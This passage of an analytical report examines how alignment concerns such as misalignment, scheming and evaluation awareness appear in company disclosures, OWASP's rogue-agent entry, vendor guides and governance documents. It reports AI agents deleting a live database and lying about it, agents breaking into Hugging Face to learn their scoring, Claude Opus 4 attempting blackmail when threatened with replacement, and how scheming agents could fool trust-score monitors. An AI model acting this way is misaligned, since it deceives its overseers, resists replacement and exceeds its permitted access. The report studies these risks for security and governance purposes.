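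The experts also rated how responsible different organisations are for dealing with each risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were to consider who ought to act, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. General-purpose developers averaged 4.9 for misalignment and 4.6 for discrimination, although they acknowledged misalignment much less often. Deployers averaged 3.8 for misalignment. Their highest score, 4.7, was for multi-agent risks, such as cascading failures, which one of the 96 deployers among the largest companies acknowledged.

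These experts are not representative of alignment researchers. Many specialised in governance, privacy, discrimination or transparency, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. They also meant different things by misalignment. One included a coding agent deleting a table from a live database, much as happened at PocketOS, and estimated that this would cost a small company perhaps thousands of dollars. Another thought a catastrophe was "quite likely" because dangerous misalignment could go undetected. Others doubted that AI systems have goals at all. The average of 39.3% combines all these views, and an expert who expects many small failures may give similar numbers to one who expects either no harm or disaster.

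The experts' estimates are probably also too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. This matters less when comparing risks, provided the experts overestimated them all to a similar degree. But the two studies are not independent. They share lead authors and a taxonomy, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded both and reviewed their designs, though it did not influence the results.

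### Why counts of American filings differ

Studies of American companies give a different impression of how many acknowledge AI risks. Companies listed in the United States must file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator. One section of the report must describe the most significant risks to the company or its securities, and a false or incomplete account can lead to fines and lawsuits.

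Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these filings for words such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* reports a steeper rise among S&P 500 companies, from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

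Company size probably explains most of the difference between 43% and 72%. The S&P 500 consists of large companies, while the Uberti-Bona Marin study covers more than 7,000 companies of all sizes. Both figures mostly describe the same round of reports despite their different dates, because Uberti-Bona Marin's team labels a filing by the year it covers, while the Conference Board appears to use the year the company filed it.

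Saeri's team estimated that only 38% of the world's 1,000 largest companies acknowledge an AI risk, even though the team collected more kinds of document than the studies of filings did, and collected them later. Part of the reason is that the sample was global: only 89 of the 200 companies had headquarters in the United States, and many of the others may never have to file a 10-K. The definition of risk also matters, because studies of filings count anything about AI that could hurt the company, whereas the MIT taxonomy mostly lists ways AI could hurt people and society.

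An insurer might warn investors that rivals may adopt AI faster and that new AI laws may raise its costs. Both American studies would count the insurer as disclosing AI risks, but it would probably score zero in *Unmitigated?*. The taxonomy's entry for competition covers developers who release unsafe systems to win a race. Its entry for governance covers rules that are too weak, while the insurer is worried about additional rules.

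Warnings like the insurer's are common. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies mentioned legal and competitive risks most. According to The Conference Board, 38% of S&P 500 companies cited damage to their reputation and 20% cited cybersecurity, and 41 companies mentioned changing regulation. Its summary has no category for misalignment. The closest risk it lists is uncertainty over who is liable when an autonomous AI system causes harm, part of a group of legal risks that six companies raised. An alignment researcher would instead want to know why the system caused the harm.

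The rapid growth in these disclosures does not show that companies understand AI risks much better than they did. The SEC has repeatedly warned companies about misleading statements on AI, and adding a sentence to a risk section takes little effort. Uberti-Bona Marin's team found an average of 2.7 different sentences about AI risk per company for 2024, and described many of the disclosures as generic. About 26% of companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. Similarly, companies wrote more about cybersecurity after the SEC issued guidance on it, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality of those disclosures improved.

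### What a company's silence can mean

A company can manage a risk without writing about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three reported measures but acknowledged none of those risks. Companies seldom said which measure addressed which risk. Some of these measures, such as limits on an agent's permissions, might still help against misalignment.

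Saeri and colleagues reached 173 companies by email and invited them to check the list of documents and add any that were missing. Sixteen responded. The others may be well or badly prepared. ISACA's poll on halting AI systems gives some reason to doubt that they are well prepared, although it did not compare companies that disclose risks with companies that don't.

A company that acknowledges a risk may not be doing anything about it. Research on environmental reporting has found that some companies use disclosure as a substitute for changing what they do. Alphabet's sentence about misaligned AI counted as a full acknowledgment, though it didn't commit the company to any action.

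Companies seem to respond modestly to their own exposure. The Delphi experts rated each industry's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a 7.4 percentage point increase in the chance that a company acknowledged the risk. Even when the experts rated an industry "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, its companies did not acknowledge it 77% of the time. The experts gave finance that rating for misalignment, but none of the 21 largest financial companies mentioned it.

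Saeri's team wants regulators and investors to ask more of large companies. Each would report on a short common list of risks, plus others that depend on its industry and its role in developing or using AI. Given the experts' ratings, misalignment would be an obvious addition for developers of general-purpose AI. Companies would also have to say which measures address which risks. The Hiroshima AI Process framework, the main international scheme for voluntary reporting, does not require this even in its May 2026 revision, so a company can describe its risk management at length without naming any risks.

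This proposal is modeled on climate reporting. After the United Kingdom made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European companies. But outsiders can compare emissions from year to year because they are measured in tonnes, and misalignment has no agreed unit. A developer required to acknowledge misalignment could comply with a sentence as vague as Alphabet's. The requirement to name the measures taken against it would be harder to satisfy with vague wording.

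## What happens to alignment ideas when they enter trade literature?

Trade writers who take up an alignment idea usually keep the harm it describes but often change the explanation. In their accounts, an agent still deceives people or deletes things it shouldn't, but they tend to blame an attacker, a bug or gradual "drift", where an alignment researcher would first suspect the training. The remedies they propose are mostly permissions, identity checks, logs and off switches.

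The easiest idea to trace is "Rogue Agents" (ASI10), the tenth entry on OWASP's list of risks for agents. OWASP has described it several times, and vendors, trainers and at least one hobbyist have restated it.

### Trend Micro's "Rogue AI" in 2024

The security company Trend Micro tried something similar before OWASP did. Its 2024 article series, *Rogue AI*, sorted rogue systems into three kinds: malicious rogues, which attackers build; subverted rogues, which attackers make from other people's systems; and accidental rogues, which cause harm without an attacker.

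Trend Micro complained that OWASP's list for language models had no entry for misalignment and did not record whether anyone had intended the harm. It praised the MIT AI Risk Repository for recording intent. But Trend Micro's own definition of misalignment covered both an AI that "has been compromised" and one "behaving in an unintended manner", so the word no longer distinguished attacks from other failures.

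Alignment research belongs mainly in the category of accidental rogues, but it fits awkwardly there. Trend Micro attributed these rogues mostly to design flaws and bugs. One of its examples is an internal help chatbot that reveals individual salaries when answering a question about career development. The chatbot has no aim of its own, and the company can fix the problem by restricting the chatbot's access to data.

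Another article in the series quoted Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, on OpenAI's model o1-preview. Apollo believed the model had the basic abilities needed for "simple in-context scheming", though not for scheming that could lead to catastrophe. Trend Micro concluded that deception can cause accidental rogue AI, and recommended making the agent's data and tools safe. This does little to stop a model from deceiving people, though it makes it harder for outsiders to mislead the model.

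### OWASP's two accounts of a rogue agent

OWASP added its own entry, on rogue agents, in December 2025. Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced it as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", which they found more unsettling than the other nine risks. Chris Hughes, who sat on the list's review board, quotes OWASP's narrower formal definition in the newsletter Resilient Cyber: "malicious or compromised AI agents" that depart from their intended function or authorised scope.

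Taken literally, the definition seems to exclude OWASP's own example, the Replit agent that deleted a live database. According to the slides *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), the agent hallucinated a maintenance task for itself, deleted the database and, in the words of Replit's chief executive, "hid it and lied about it". This account mentions no attacker, and calling the agent malicious would assume a motive nobody has established.

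The slides contain both accounts. Their one-line summary of the entry describes "compromised or malicious agents" acting as "autonomous insider threats". Palo Alto Networks' guide repeats that summary almost word for word, so the vendor took its insider language from OWASP. On a later slide, Sotiropoulos says the agent becomes "misaligned or compromised", and lists repeated injections, behavioural drift and compromised components as the causes. Of these, only drift can clearly happen without an attacker.

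The two accounts probably come from the longer guide behind the list, OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), which treats them as separate threats. The first, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems", covers malicious or compromised agents. The second, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", can arise "without direct malicious input" and differs from hallucination because it comes from the model's reasoning. For this second threat, OWASP recommends training models to refuse harmful tasks and looking for inconsistencies that might reveal deception, and it refers to work by Anthropic and OpenAI. The top-ten list replaces these two threats with one entry, whose name and definition follow the security version.

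Even the guide is inconsistent. In its detailed taxonomy, misaligned and deceptive behaviours occur "when attackers exploit prompt injection vulnerabilities" or an AI's tendency to bypass constraints. Some of its examples also lack context. In one, an agent gets a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. OWASP calls this "real-world agentic deception", but it comes from a safety test of GPT-4 that OpenAI reported in 2023. In another, a military drone treats its operator's abort command as an obstacle. The US Air Force officer who told that story later said it was a thought experiment.

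Sotiropoulos also has a slide titled "'Deceptive' Behaviours not a Terminator Movie". It cites an OpenAI paper for the point that an emphasis on supplying answers makes hallucinations worse. Because this explains the behaviour by how models are trained, it is closer to alignment research than most of the slides. But a model that makes up an answer isn't necessarily concealing anything, and OWASP's own guide separates hallucination from deception.

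Several research terms appear unchanged in retellings of the entry. PointGuard AI lists "goal drift and scheming" and reward hacking among the common patterns, along with hijacked workflows, collusion and self-replication. The recommended reading is less useful for understanding those terms. Snyk suggests two research papers. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, which PointGuard AI also links to, is about hostile content that takes control of a group of agents.

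The other paper, *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025), is about confused agents that act while uncertain and make the whole team fail. Snyk, however, describes it as dealing with "emergent malicious behavior". Neither paper is about scheming or reward hacking, so a security engineer could read both and still not know why some researchers think training might produce these behaviors.

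### Six retellings of the entry

Three other accounts are useful alongside those of Palo Alto Networks, PointGuard AI and Snyk. *Rogue Agents Vulnerability in LLM* is a page by SecureFlag, a training company. In *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, Velida, a software developer, applies OWASP's advice to a personal project, a chatbot that answers questions about health data. *OWASP ASI10 Explained* is by Zealynx, a firm that sells security audits, partly to cryptocurrency businesses.

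| Source | Why the agent goes rogue | What the risk covers | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | An attacker or accumulated errors | Deceiving people and harmful actions | Behaviour monitoring, blocking data theft and attackers' servers, isolation |
| PointGuard AI | Compromise or pursuit of a metric | Scheming, reward hacking, hijacking, self-replication | Agent identities, trust scores, behavioural manifests, kill switches |
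| SecureFlag | Compromise, often by injection | Data theft, sabotage, self-replication | Logs, isolation, monitoring, identities, short-lived credentials |
| Snyk | Drift, often after a poisoned input | Also influence over other agents and staff | Declared intent, audits of outputs, isolation, kill switches |
| Velida | Model changes, bugs, misconfiguration or compromise | Any unintended behaviour | Read-only tools, logs, a kill switch |
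| Zealynx | The agent's own optimisation | Reward hacking, specification gaming, deception, growing autonomy | Hard limits, several success measures, checkpoints, testing under pressure |

SecureFlag changes the cause of rogue behaviour most. PointGuard AI gives three scenarios: an agent that keeps stealing data after its poisoned source is gone, an agent that copies itself, and an agent that deletes production backups because its job is to minimise costs. SecureFlag includes versions of the first two, both of which begin with an injection or compromise. It omits the cost-cutting agent, the only one that needs no attacker. Its list of harms includes "deleting backups" under "operational sabotage", so a trainee would learn that a rogue agent may do this, but not that a cost target could be the reason.

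Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that an agent may be "misaligned through cumulative errors", without any attacker. Its four remedies cover fewer cases. One blocks data theft, and another blocks contact with command and control servers, which attackers use to direct hacked software. Neither would stop an agent from deleting its own company's database. The company's separate blog post, *Preventing AI Agents from Going Rogue*, concentrates on manipulation by malicious actors.

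PointGuard AI keeps the causes and the scope, but its remedies mostly address a different problem. A cryptographic identity can show which agent deleted the backups, but not whether it was reward hacking. A behavioural trust score is even less useful against scheming, because a scheming agent would behave well under observation and earn a high score. If the company then gave high-scoring agents more freedom, the score would help the scheming agent. The kill switch would work on either kind of agent once somebody noticed the problem.

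Velida treats misalignment as something like ordinary unreliability, in which the agent might change when Anthropic updates its model or somebody accidentally alters its instructions. The "OWASP definition" Velida gives includes misconfiguration and "model issues", unlike the one Hughes quotes. This loses the idea of a model pursuing an aim, but the resulting design is sound. The chatbot's 12 tools can only read data, so even a scheming version could not use them to delete anything. It could still give bad health advice, which Velida's suggested alert for more than five tool calls in one turn would not catch.

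Zealynx stays closest to alignment research. It calls ASI10 the "umbrella item for misalignment in deployment" and says that none of its four main patterns needs an attacker. It also proposes remedies that address misalignment, such as comparing what an agent's operator rewards with what the operator considers safe, and testing the agent on tasks where the fastest route breaks a rule.

Zealynx applies research terms too broadly. It counts omitting uncertainty or hiding a failed subtask as deceptive alignment, which in research means behaving well in order to protect a different goal. An agent may hide a failed step only because its training rewarded confident reports. Zealynx also warns that an agent with a single measure of success "will learn unsafe shortcuts". That can happen if the measure reaches the agent through training, instructions or memory. An agent can't learn from a figure that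 appears only on a manager's dashboard, although the manager may use that figure to choose a worse agent.

### Drift assumes that the agent started out right

Most of these accounts use the term "drift," which changes the research idea more than their talk of attackers does. In Snyk's fictional example, an agent called Indexer maintains a company's search index "flawlessly" for months. Then it reads a poisoned document suggesting that the most-opened documents are the most valuable. Indexer gradually pushes security advisories down the results because few people open them. Every action is within its permissions, and investigators find no policy violation.

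The story explains well how actions that look reasonable one by one can add up to harm. But in the story, Indexer once behaved well and could be restored to that state. Alignment researchers worry that training may have given a model the wrong goal before the customer switched it on. In that case there is no earlier good behavior to restore, and a monitor that compares the agent with its own past will treat the fault as normal.

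If a monitor learned its baseline from the customer support agent that closed every ticket with a polite message, it would record a steady score of 80 each week and raise no alarm. If the developer then fixed the agent, the score would fall to 70, the honest version's score, and the monitor might flag the repair as a fault. SecureFlag's advice to restore a rogue agent from a "trusted baseline" has the same weakness, since the restored agent would go back to closing tickets without solving anything.

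Snyk's partial answer is for companies to write down what each agent should read, do and produce, and to block anything else while the agent runs. The agent is then checked against what the company intended rather than against its own past behavior. Snyk admits that most teams have never written such a specification. Writing one is hard because people struggle to state exactly what they want, which is also why reward hacking occurs. Snyk's more practical suggestion is that staff regularly check whether important documents still turn up in searches, which would expose the problem whether Indexer had drifted or had always been wrong.

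### Is an AI agent like an employee?

Both literatures have compared AI agents to insiders. Anthropic used the comparison in 2025 for models that blackmailed an executive, and OWASP included it in its summary of ASI10. The vendor Alice writes of "an insider turning against you". *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, August 2026) applied it to a July incident in which OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Schuett argued that traditional controls are not enough for software that improvises with legitimate credentials. Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, argued more conservatively that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit.

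Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same comparison that October. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. The order of publication doesn't prove borrowing, because security teams already had insider-risk programmes and several writers could have arrived at the comparison independently.

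The insider comparison describes the access problem accurately, because an agent, like an employee, is already inside the company's defences and has valid credentials. A company can restrict the insider's credentials, keep records and require approval for large payments without knowing whether the insider is careless, compromised or disloyal. The comparison is broader than OWASP's "malicious or compromised" because it also covers honest mistakes.

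The comparison with human insiders works less well for motives. Companies watch employees for signs such as grievances or money trouble, and Snyk points out that agents give no such cues. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in and found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, which few insider-risk programmes would look for. Deterrence is also doubtful. The threat of dismissal keeps many employees honest, but in Anthropic's experiments the threat of replacement alone led Claude Opus 4 to attempt blackmail in most runs.

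Employees also differ from one another, while many agents may run on the same model. Suppose a company requires two people to approve each payment, and each would wrongly approve a fraudulent one 1% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both approve it with probability:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Two copies of one model may make the same mistake on the same payment. In the worst case they always fail together, and the probability that both fail stays at 1 in 100. A company that replaces both approvers with copies of one model could lose most of the protection even though its written procedure looks unchanged.

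Agents can also do damage faster than most employees. Snyk compares rogue agents with the automated trading system at Knight Capital. In 2012, after a faulty software update, the company lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Nobody had attacked it, and every trade was authorised.

Some of the differences between agents and employees favour the employer. A company can put an agent through the same difficult situation a thousand times, or recreate its exact state after an incident to see what it would do again, provided the company has kept the records and still has access to the same model. It cannot do this with a job applicant or an employee. Snyk therefore recommends saving a suspect agent's memory, recent actions and working context before shutting it down. Repeated tests are less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested.

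Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, covers more than access. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. Employers normally enforce such rules through discipline, but Microsoft trains its own models and can try to train them to comply.

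The rule addresses what the PocketOS agent did when it ran into a credential problem, so here a company document includes an alignment concern along with its cause and a matching remedy. The rule is still only an intention, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

### What red teaming and human oversight kept and lost

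Red teaming came to AI from security, and trade writers have since readopted it with some additions. OWASP recommends it for finding inconsistencies between a model's outputs and its expected reasoning, which is close to what alignment researchers do. Sotiropoulos recommends testing for rogue behaviour as well as injection, cascading failures and supply-chain tampering. In both literatures, the tester still tries to make the system fail.

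When alignment ideas enter trade literature, tests that involve no attacker are the part most easily lost. Zealynx says most teams check whether an agent obeys a malicious instruction, and far fewer check whether it invents a forbidden shortcut under pressure to hit a target. Zealynx sells the second kind of test and gives no figures, so it may be exaggerating the gap. The distinction is still useful. To test for shortcuts, a team could give an agent a legitimate task and a deadline, withhold a permission it needs, and watch what it does.

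The result is also harder to act on because a deployer usually can't retrain the model. The tendency may remain even after the company closes the route the tester found.

The idea of human oversight has lost more of its meaning in trade literature. Alignment researchers ask how people can supervise a system whose work they cannot judge. Trade guides mostly reduce this question to an approval step, often called "human in the loop". But OWASP lists "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" as a threat in which an attacker exploits the limits of people's attention. It suggests automating low-risk decisions and reserving human review for high-risk ones.

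Suppose agents send a reviewer 1,000 requests a day. At two minutes each, the reviewer can handle 240 in an eight-hour day. If the company automates the 800 least risky, the remaining 200 fit. This solves the volume problem, but if the reviewer can't tell a safe database change from a dangerous one, all 200 approvals may be worthless, no matter how long the reviewer spends on each.

OWASP comes closer to the research problem when it recommends that a second model check an agent for significant departures from its goal. A second model can review far more work than a person can. But the experiments in which Claude models gave false labels to protect behaviour they approved of show that the second model also needs supervision. Snyk makes a similar point about "watchdog" agents and proposes giving them a narrow job and no power except to raise an alarm.

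### Is the usable version good enough?

Many security practitioners would say that translation makes a research idea useful, because a company can revoke a credential but can't do much with the news that its model might be scheming. OWASP's list gave Velida, working alone on a side project, a reason to check what the chatbot could access and how to cut it off. Researchers see value in the format too. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) uses an OWASP guide to put research on groups of interacting agents into practice, including research on risks nobody has yet observed.

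This is a good argument for limits such as Velida's read-only tools and Zealynx's hard caps on transactions, which restrain an agent whatever made it misbehave. It is a weaker argument for remedies that depend on a particular cause, and a company considering those needs to know what the translation left out. For example, blocking attackers' servers helps only if there are attackers, and comparing an agent's behavior with its past behavior helps only if it behaved well before.

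Trade literature can also be practical without this loss. Zealynx kept the cause and still produced advice that a builder can follow, and Snyk found concrete checks for harm that no permission system would detect. SC Media observes that OWASP's remedies repeatedly return to software supply-chain discipline, such as signed components, approved lists and isolated environments. These sensible habits spread more easily than a test for forbidden shortcuts, perhaps because security teams already have them.

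Six retellings of one entry are too few to show how often trade writers drop the original cause. They are not a random sample, and most of the writers sell something that fits the remedy they recommend. They also share a source, so when several repeat "malicious or compromised", they are largely copying OWASP's wording. Length matters too, since Palo Alto Networks gives the entry one page and Zealynx gives it a whole article. The six do show that readers of the same OWASP entry can come away with opposite ideas of whether a rogue agent needs an attacker, and that OWASP's own documents support both.

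## Which alignment concerns drop out, and why?

Five concerns of alignment researchers are rare or absent in trade documents: evaluation awareness, scheming by a model as purchased, dangerous capabilities, racing between developers, and concentration of power. Misbehaving agents do appear in these documents, usually under other names. The authors' professional backgrounds explain a good deal of what security lists omit, and the law explains much of what companies omit, but neither explains very well why concentration of power is missing.

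### Absent, or under another name?

Evaluation awareness, where a model notices that it is being tested, is the hardest concern to find. Among the trade documents discussed so far, only the six security agencies' guidance warns of it. More general doubts about testing are easier to find. Saeri and colleagues quote Microsoft on "numerous limitations to current approaches to evaluations" and IBM on metrics that fail to measure a risk as intended, and they classify both statements under governance failure. Microsoft and IBM worry that a test may measure poorly, which a better test would fix. A better test might not fix evaluation awareness, because the model could notice that test too and behave well on it.

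The trade literature omits the possibility that a customer might buy a model that already schemes, although IBM's guide to agents and PointGuard AI's list both use the word "scheming". Most vendors describe agents that go wrong later, after an attack or through drift. *From Assistant to Agent*, a paper by the vendor Credo AI, lists "unpredictable autonomy", "unintended actions" and self-modification among the technical risks of agents. A misaligned model would take unintended actions, but so would a buggy one, so the term "unintended actions" gives readers no reason to ask about training.

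The trade literature discusses dangerous capabilities mainly as something criminals will have. Companies warn that attackers will use AI to write malware or imitate executives, but they seldom ask whether a model they deployed themselves could do the same unprompted.

A few statements come close to the concern about racing between developers. One is Wolters Kluwer's remark about vendors cutting corners. In another, the software company Palantir told the Australian government that "self-regulation will not be enough to combat profit motives". Saeri's team also classified this as governance failure. They found nothing about concentration of power.

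Multi-agent risks are prominent in one kind of trade document and nearly absent from another. Two of OWASP's ten entries for agents, forged messages and cascading failures, are about agents affecting one another, but only one of the 100 largest companies mentions such risks.

### A count of more than 1,000 governance documents

Trade writers draw on laws, standards and official guidance, and there is a systematic count for these documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative produced it with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that keeps an archive of AI governance documents called AGORA. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025), the pilot, covered more than 950 documents. An update in April 2026 brought the total to over 1,000 (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

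CSET explains that the researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. A test on six documents is weak evidence that a thousand classifications are accurate. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes a fuller validation study as still under way.

Multi-agent risks and AI welfare are the least covered risks, while security vulnerabilities are among the most covered. "Governance failure" also ranks near the top, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative writes in its *AI Governance Map* that the model misunderstands this category, so "we cannot use the conclusion". It also reports that the model tends to overestimate coverage in documents that use governance language, as most laws do.

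Misalignment is in neither the top five nor the bottom five. The figure for it comes from *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, in which Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) analysed the archive's 684 US federal documents dated between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They counted a document as detailed if it set out explicit measures against the risk, typically in a paragraph or more.

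| Risk | Documents mentioning it | Share of 684 | Detailed documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI security vulnerabilities | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics (racing) | 251 | 36.7% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| Misalignment | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 |
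| AI welfare | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Misalignment ties with toxic content and environmental harm for 17th of the 24 risks. The few documents that mention misalignment are detailed about as often as those that mention security vulnerabilities (26% compared with 22%).

The high count for racing is surprising, since none of the 100 largest companies mentions racing, and the count may be wrong. A document should count only if it treats the race as a danger, but a bill about beating China to better AI uses much the same vocabulary, so a model that over-counts could easily include it.

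The texts are mostly American government documents, and many are proposals that never became law. The archive leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Hung's team counts a minor bill the same as a major executive order, and its cut-off date excludes the six agencies' guidance of May 2026. The counts are useful for showing large differences, such as 332 against 38.

Alignment evidently gets more space in documents about frontier models than in documents written for everybody else, which may explain why a smaller study seems to contradict these findings. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 prominent laws, frameworks and company policies on 29 risks, from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (provisions with enforcement). "Alignment and control" averaged 1.04, the highest of eight categories, though 1 means only that a document mentions the risk. AI laboratories'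 policies pull the average up. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's each scored 2.3, while the European Union's AI Act scored 1.3. Franklin chose the documents partly for their relevance to the most capable models, yet monitoring for deceptive alignment still scored close to zero. One person did the scoring, so small differences mean little.

### Deployers cannot retrain the model

A company that buys access to a model cannot change what the model learned. This may be a sensible reason to leave the model's goals to the developer, but it doesn't fully explain why documents for deployers omit misalignment, because they cover other faults that arise in training. OWASP lists model poisoning and hallucination and suggests ways of coping with them, even though a deployer usually cannot fix either by retraining the model. A deployer could similarly cope with possible misalignment by limiting the model's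 permissions and asking the developer for its test results.

A focus on deployment may partly explain why concerns about training drop out. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Lifecycle Stages* reports that governance documents mention risks most often at deployment and monitoring, and less often during data collection and processing. Someone who reads about risk only at deployment has little reason to ask what happened in training.

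The explanation also predicts that developers themselves will write about misalignment. Two of the 13 general-purpose developers among the 100 largest companies acknowledge it, and none of the other 87 companies does. If developing models made no difference, the chance that both companies would happen to be developers is:

13/100 × 12/99 ≈ 1.6%

So developers are probably more likely to raise the subject. But if the job of worrying about misalignment had passed to them, most of them should mention it. If each had an 80% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that two or fewer out of 13 would mention it is about one in a million.

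That figure makes the evidence look much stronger than it is, because ten of the 13 companies mainly do something other than train models, such as selling chips, phones or cloud services. Of the three whose main AI role is training models, only Alphabet acknowledges misalignment. Under the same assumption, the chance that at most one of the three would do so is about 10%, which is weak evidence. The study also leaves out model cards, OpenAI and Anthropic, which weakens the evidence further.

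The developers' near silence is therefore moderate evidence against the explanation when applied to corporate documents, but hardly any evidence against it when applied to technical ones. OWASP's treatment of poisoning and hallucination is a stronger objection. A deployer who leaves the matter to the developer has to read the developer's system cards, because the developer's annual report probably won't mention it.

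### Do incidents or sales decide what gets listed?

Lists built from incidents favour problems that people have already recorded. This would explain why they omit evaluation awareness, since a model that notices a test and behaves well leaves no damage to report. But OWASP's voters kept prompt injection first even though it had few recorded incidents, and they could have made the same exception for scheming.

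The next edition of OWASP's agentic list will be a fair test of whether incidents drive what these lists cover. The current edition predates the Hugging Face break-in, in which the agents seemed mainly interested in how OpenAI scored them. If incidents drive the lists, the new edition should cover agents that try to game their tests. If it describes the break-in only as stolen access, the authors' choices must explain the omission.

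Another possible explanation is that vendors describe the risks they can sell a remedy for. If so, organizations with nothing to sell should cover more risks, but the evidence is mixed. The six security agencies discuss deception and evaluation. NIST, which also sells nothing, gave misalignment no category in its generative AI profile, and few federal documents mention misalignment.

Vendors can also sell remedies for misalignment. Zealynx, for example, sells tests for forbidden shortcuts. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 frameworks, and one framework tells companies to "implement AI alignment validation system" to address misalignment, though such a system may not work. Commercial interest seems to influence which remedy a vendor recommends more than which risks it is willing to name.

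Trade publications do tell their readers about catastrophic risk, but as news and seldom as an item on a checklist. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* told IT professionals that experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

### Companies write about what the law already names

Laws cover discrimination, privacy and copyright, but almost none cover misalignment. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without specifying how to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which Edelman called symbolic structures. These demonstrated good faith whether or not they changed who got hired, and judges came to accept them as signs of compliance.

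Applied to AI, Edelman's work suggests that companies will write most about harms that could get them sued, and that their measures will be visible and general, only loosely tied to any particular harm. Company disclosures fit both predictions. The largest companies acknowledge discrimination more than any other risk, and they seldom say which risk a measure addresses.

The federal documents help identify which laws matter. More of them mention dangerous capabilities (123) than discrimination (87), but companies acknowledge discrimination ten times as often as dangerous capabilities. AI-specific documents can't be the reason for that, and older anti-discrimination law, which the archive leaves out, is a more likely one. Copyright follows the same pattern. Of the 100 companies, 25 mention the devaluation of human creativity, compared with only 16 of the 684 federal documents, and the companies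 mostly mean their own intellectual property.

Across all 24 risks, the number of federal documents that mention a risk and the number of companies that acknowledge it have a rank correlation of about 0.43. With only 24 risks, the true relationship could be anything from negligible to strong. Still, federal attention seems to predict which risks companies acknowledge better than experts' severity ratings do, since those ratings showed no clear relationship with acknowledgement.

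Legal pressure explains disclosures, and probably syllabuses, much better than it explains security lists, since no statute required OWASP's volunteers to rank prompt injection first. Edelman's account predicts that if a law required large companies to address misalignment, they would adopt policies and appoint responsible officers within a year or two, whether or not anyone's models behaved better.

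The reporting duties that existed in August 2026 were narrower than that. According to Saeri and colleagues, California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which keeps the reports confidential, and the European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Neither duty applies to ordinary deployers or gives them access to the reports.

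### Security and privacy specialists keep what they can treat

The authors' training is another explanation, and the sociologist Andrew Abbott's work helps make it precise. *The System of Professions* (1988) describes professions as competing for jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a kind of problem. A profession earns jurisdiction by diagnosing and treating the problem. It can also take over another profession's problem by redescribing that problem as a case of something it already treats.

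This predicts that security writers should keep the harms that alignment researchers describe, replace the cause with one that security can diagnose, and drop whatever doesn't fit the new cause, which is a more specific prediction than that people write about what they know. Summaries of OWASP's entry on rogue agents did something close to this when they called the agents "autonomous insider threats". The six agencies almost openly claim jurisdiction when they call AI systems "fundamentally IT systems". Brenda Leong of IAPP did much the same for data protection.

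Abbott's account also fits multi-agent risks well. Engineers know cascading failures from power grids and computer networks, so OWASP's volunteers could easily adopt them as a category, but lawmakers have no comparable one. Hung and colleagues observe that risks matching established regulatory categories tend to get wider coverage, and give multi-agent risks as an example of risks that don't match one. Franklin, using different documents, similarly concludes that governance covers the risks institutions already have tools to address.

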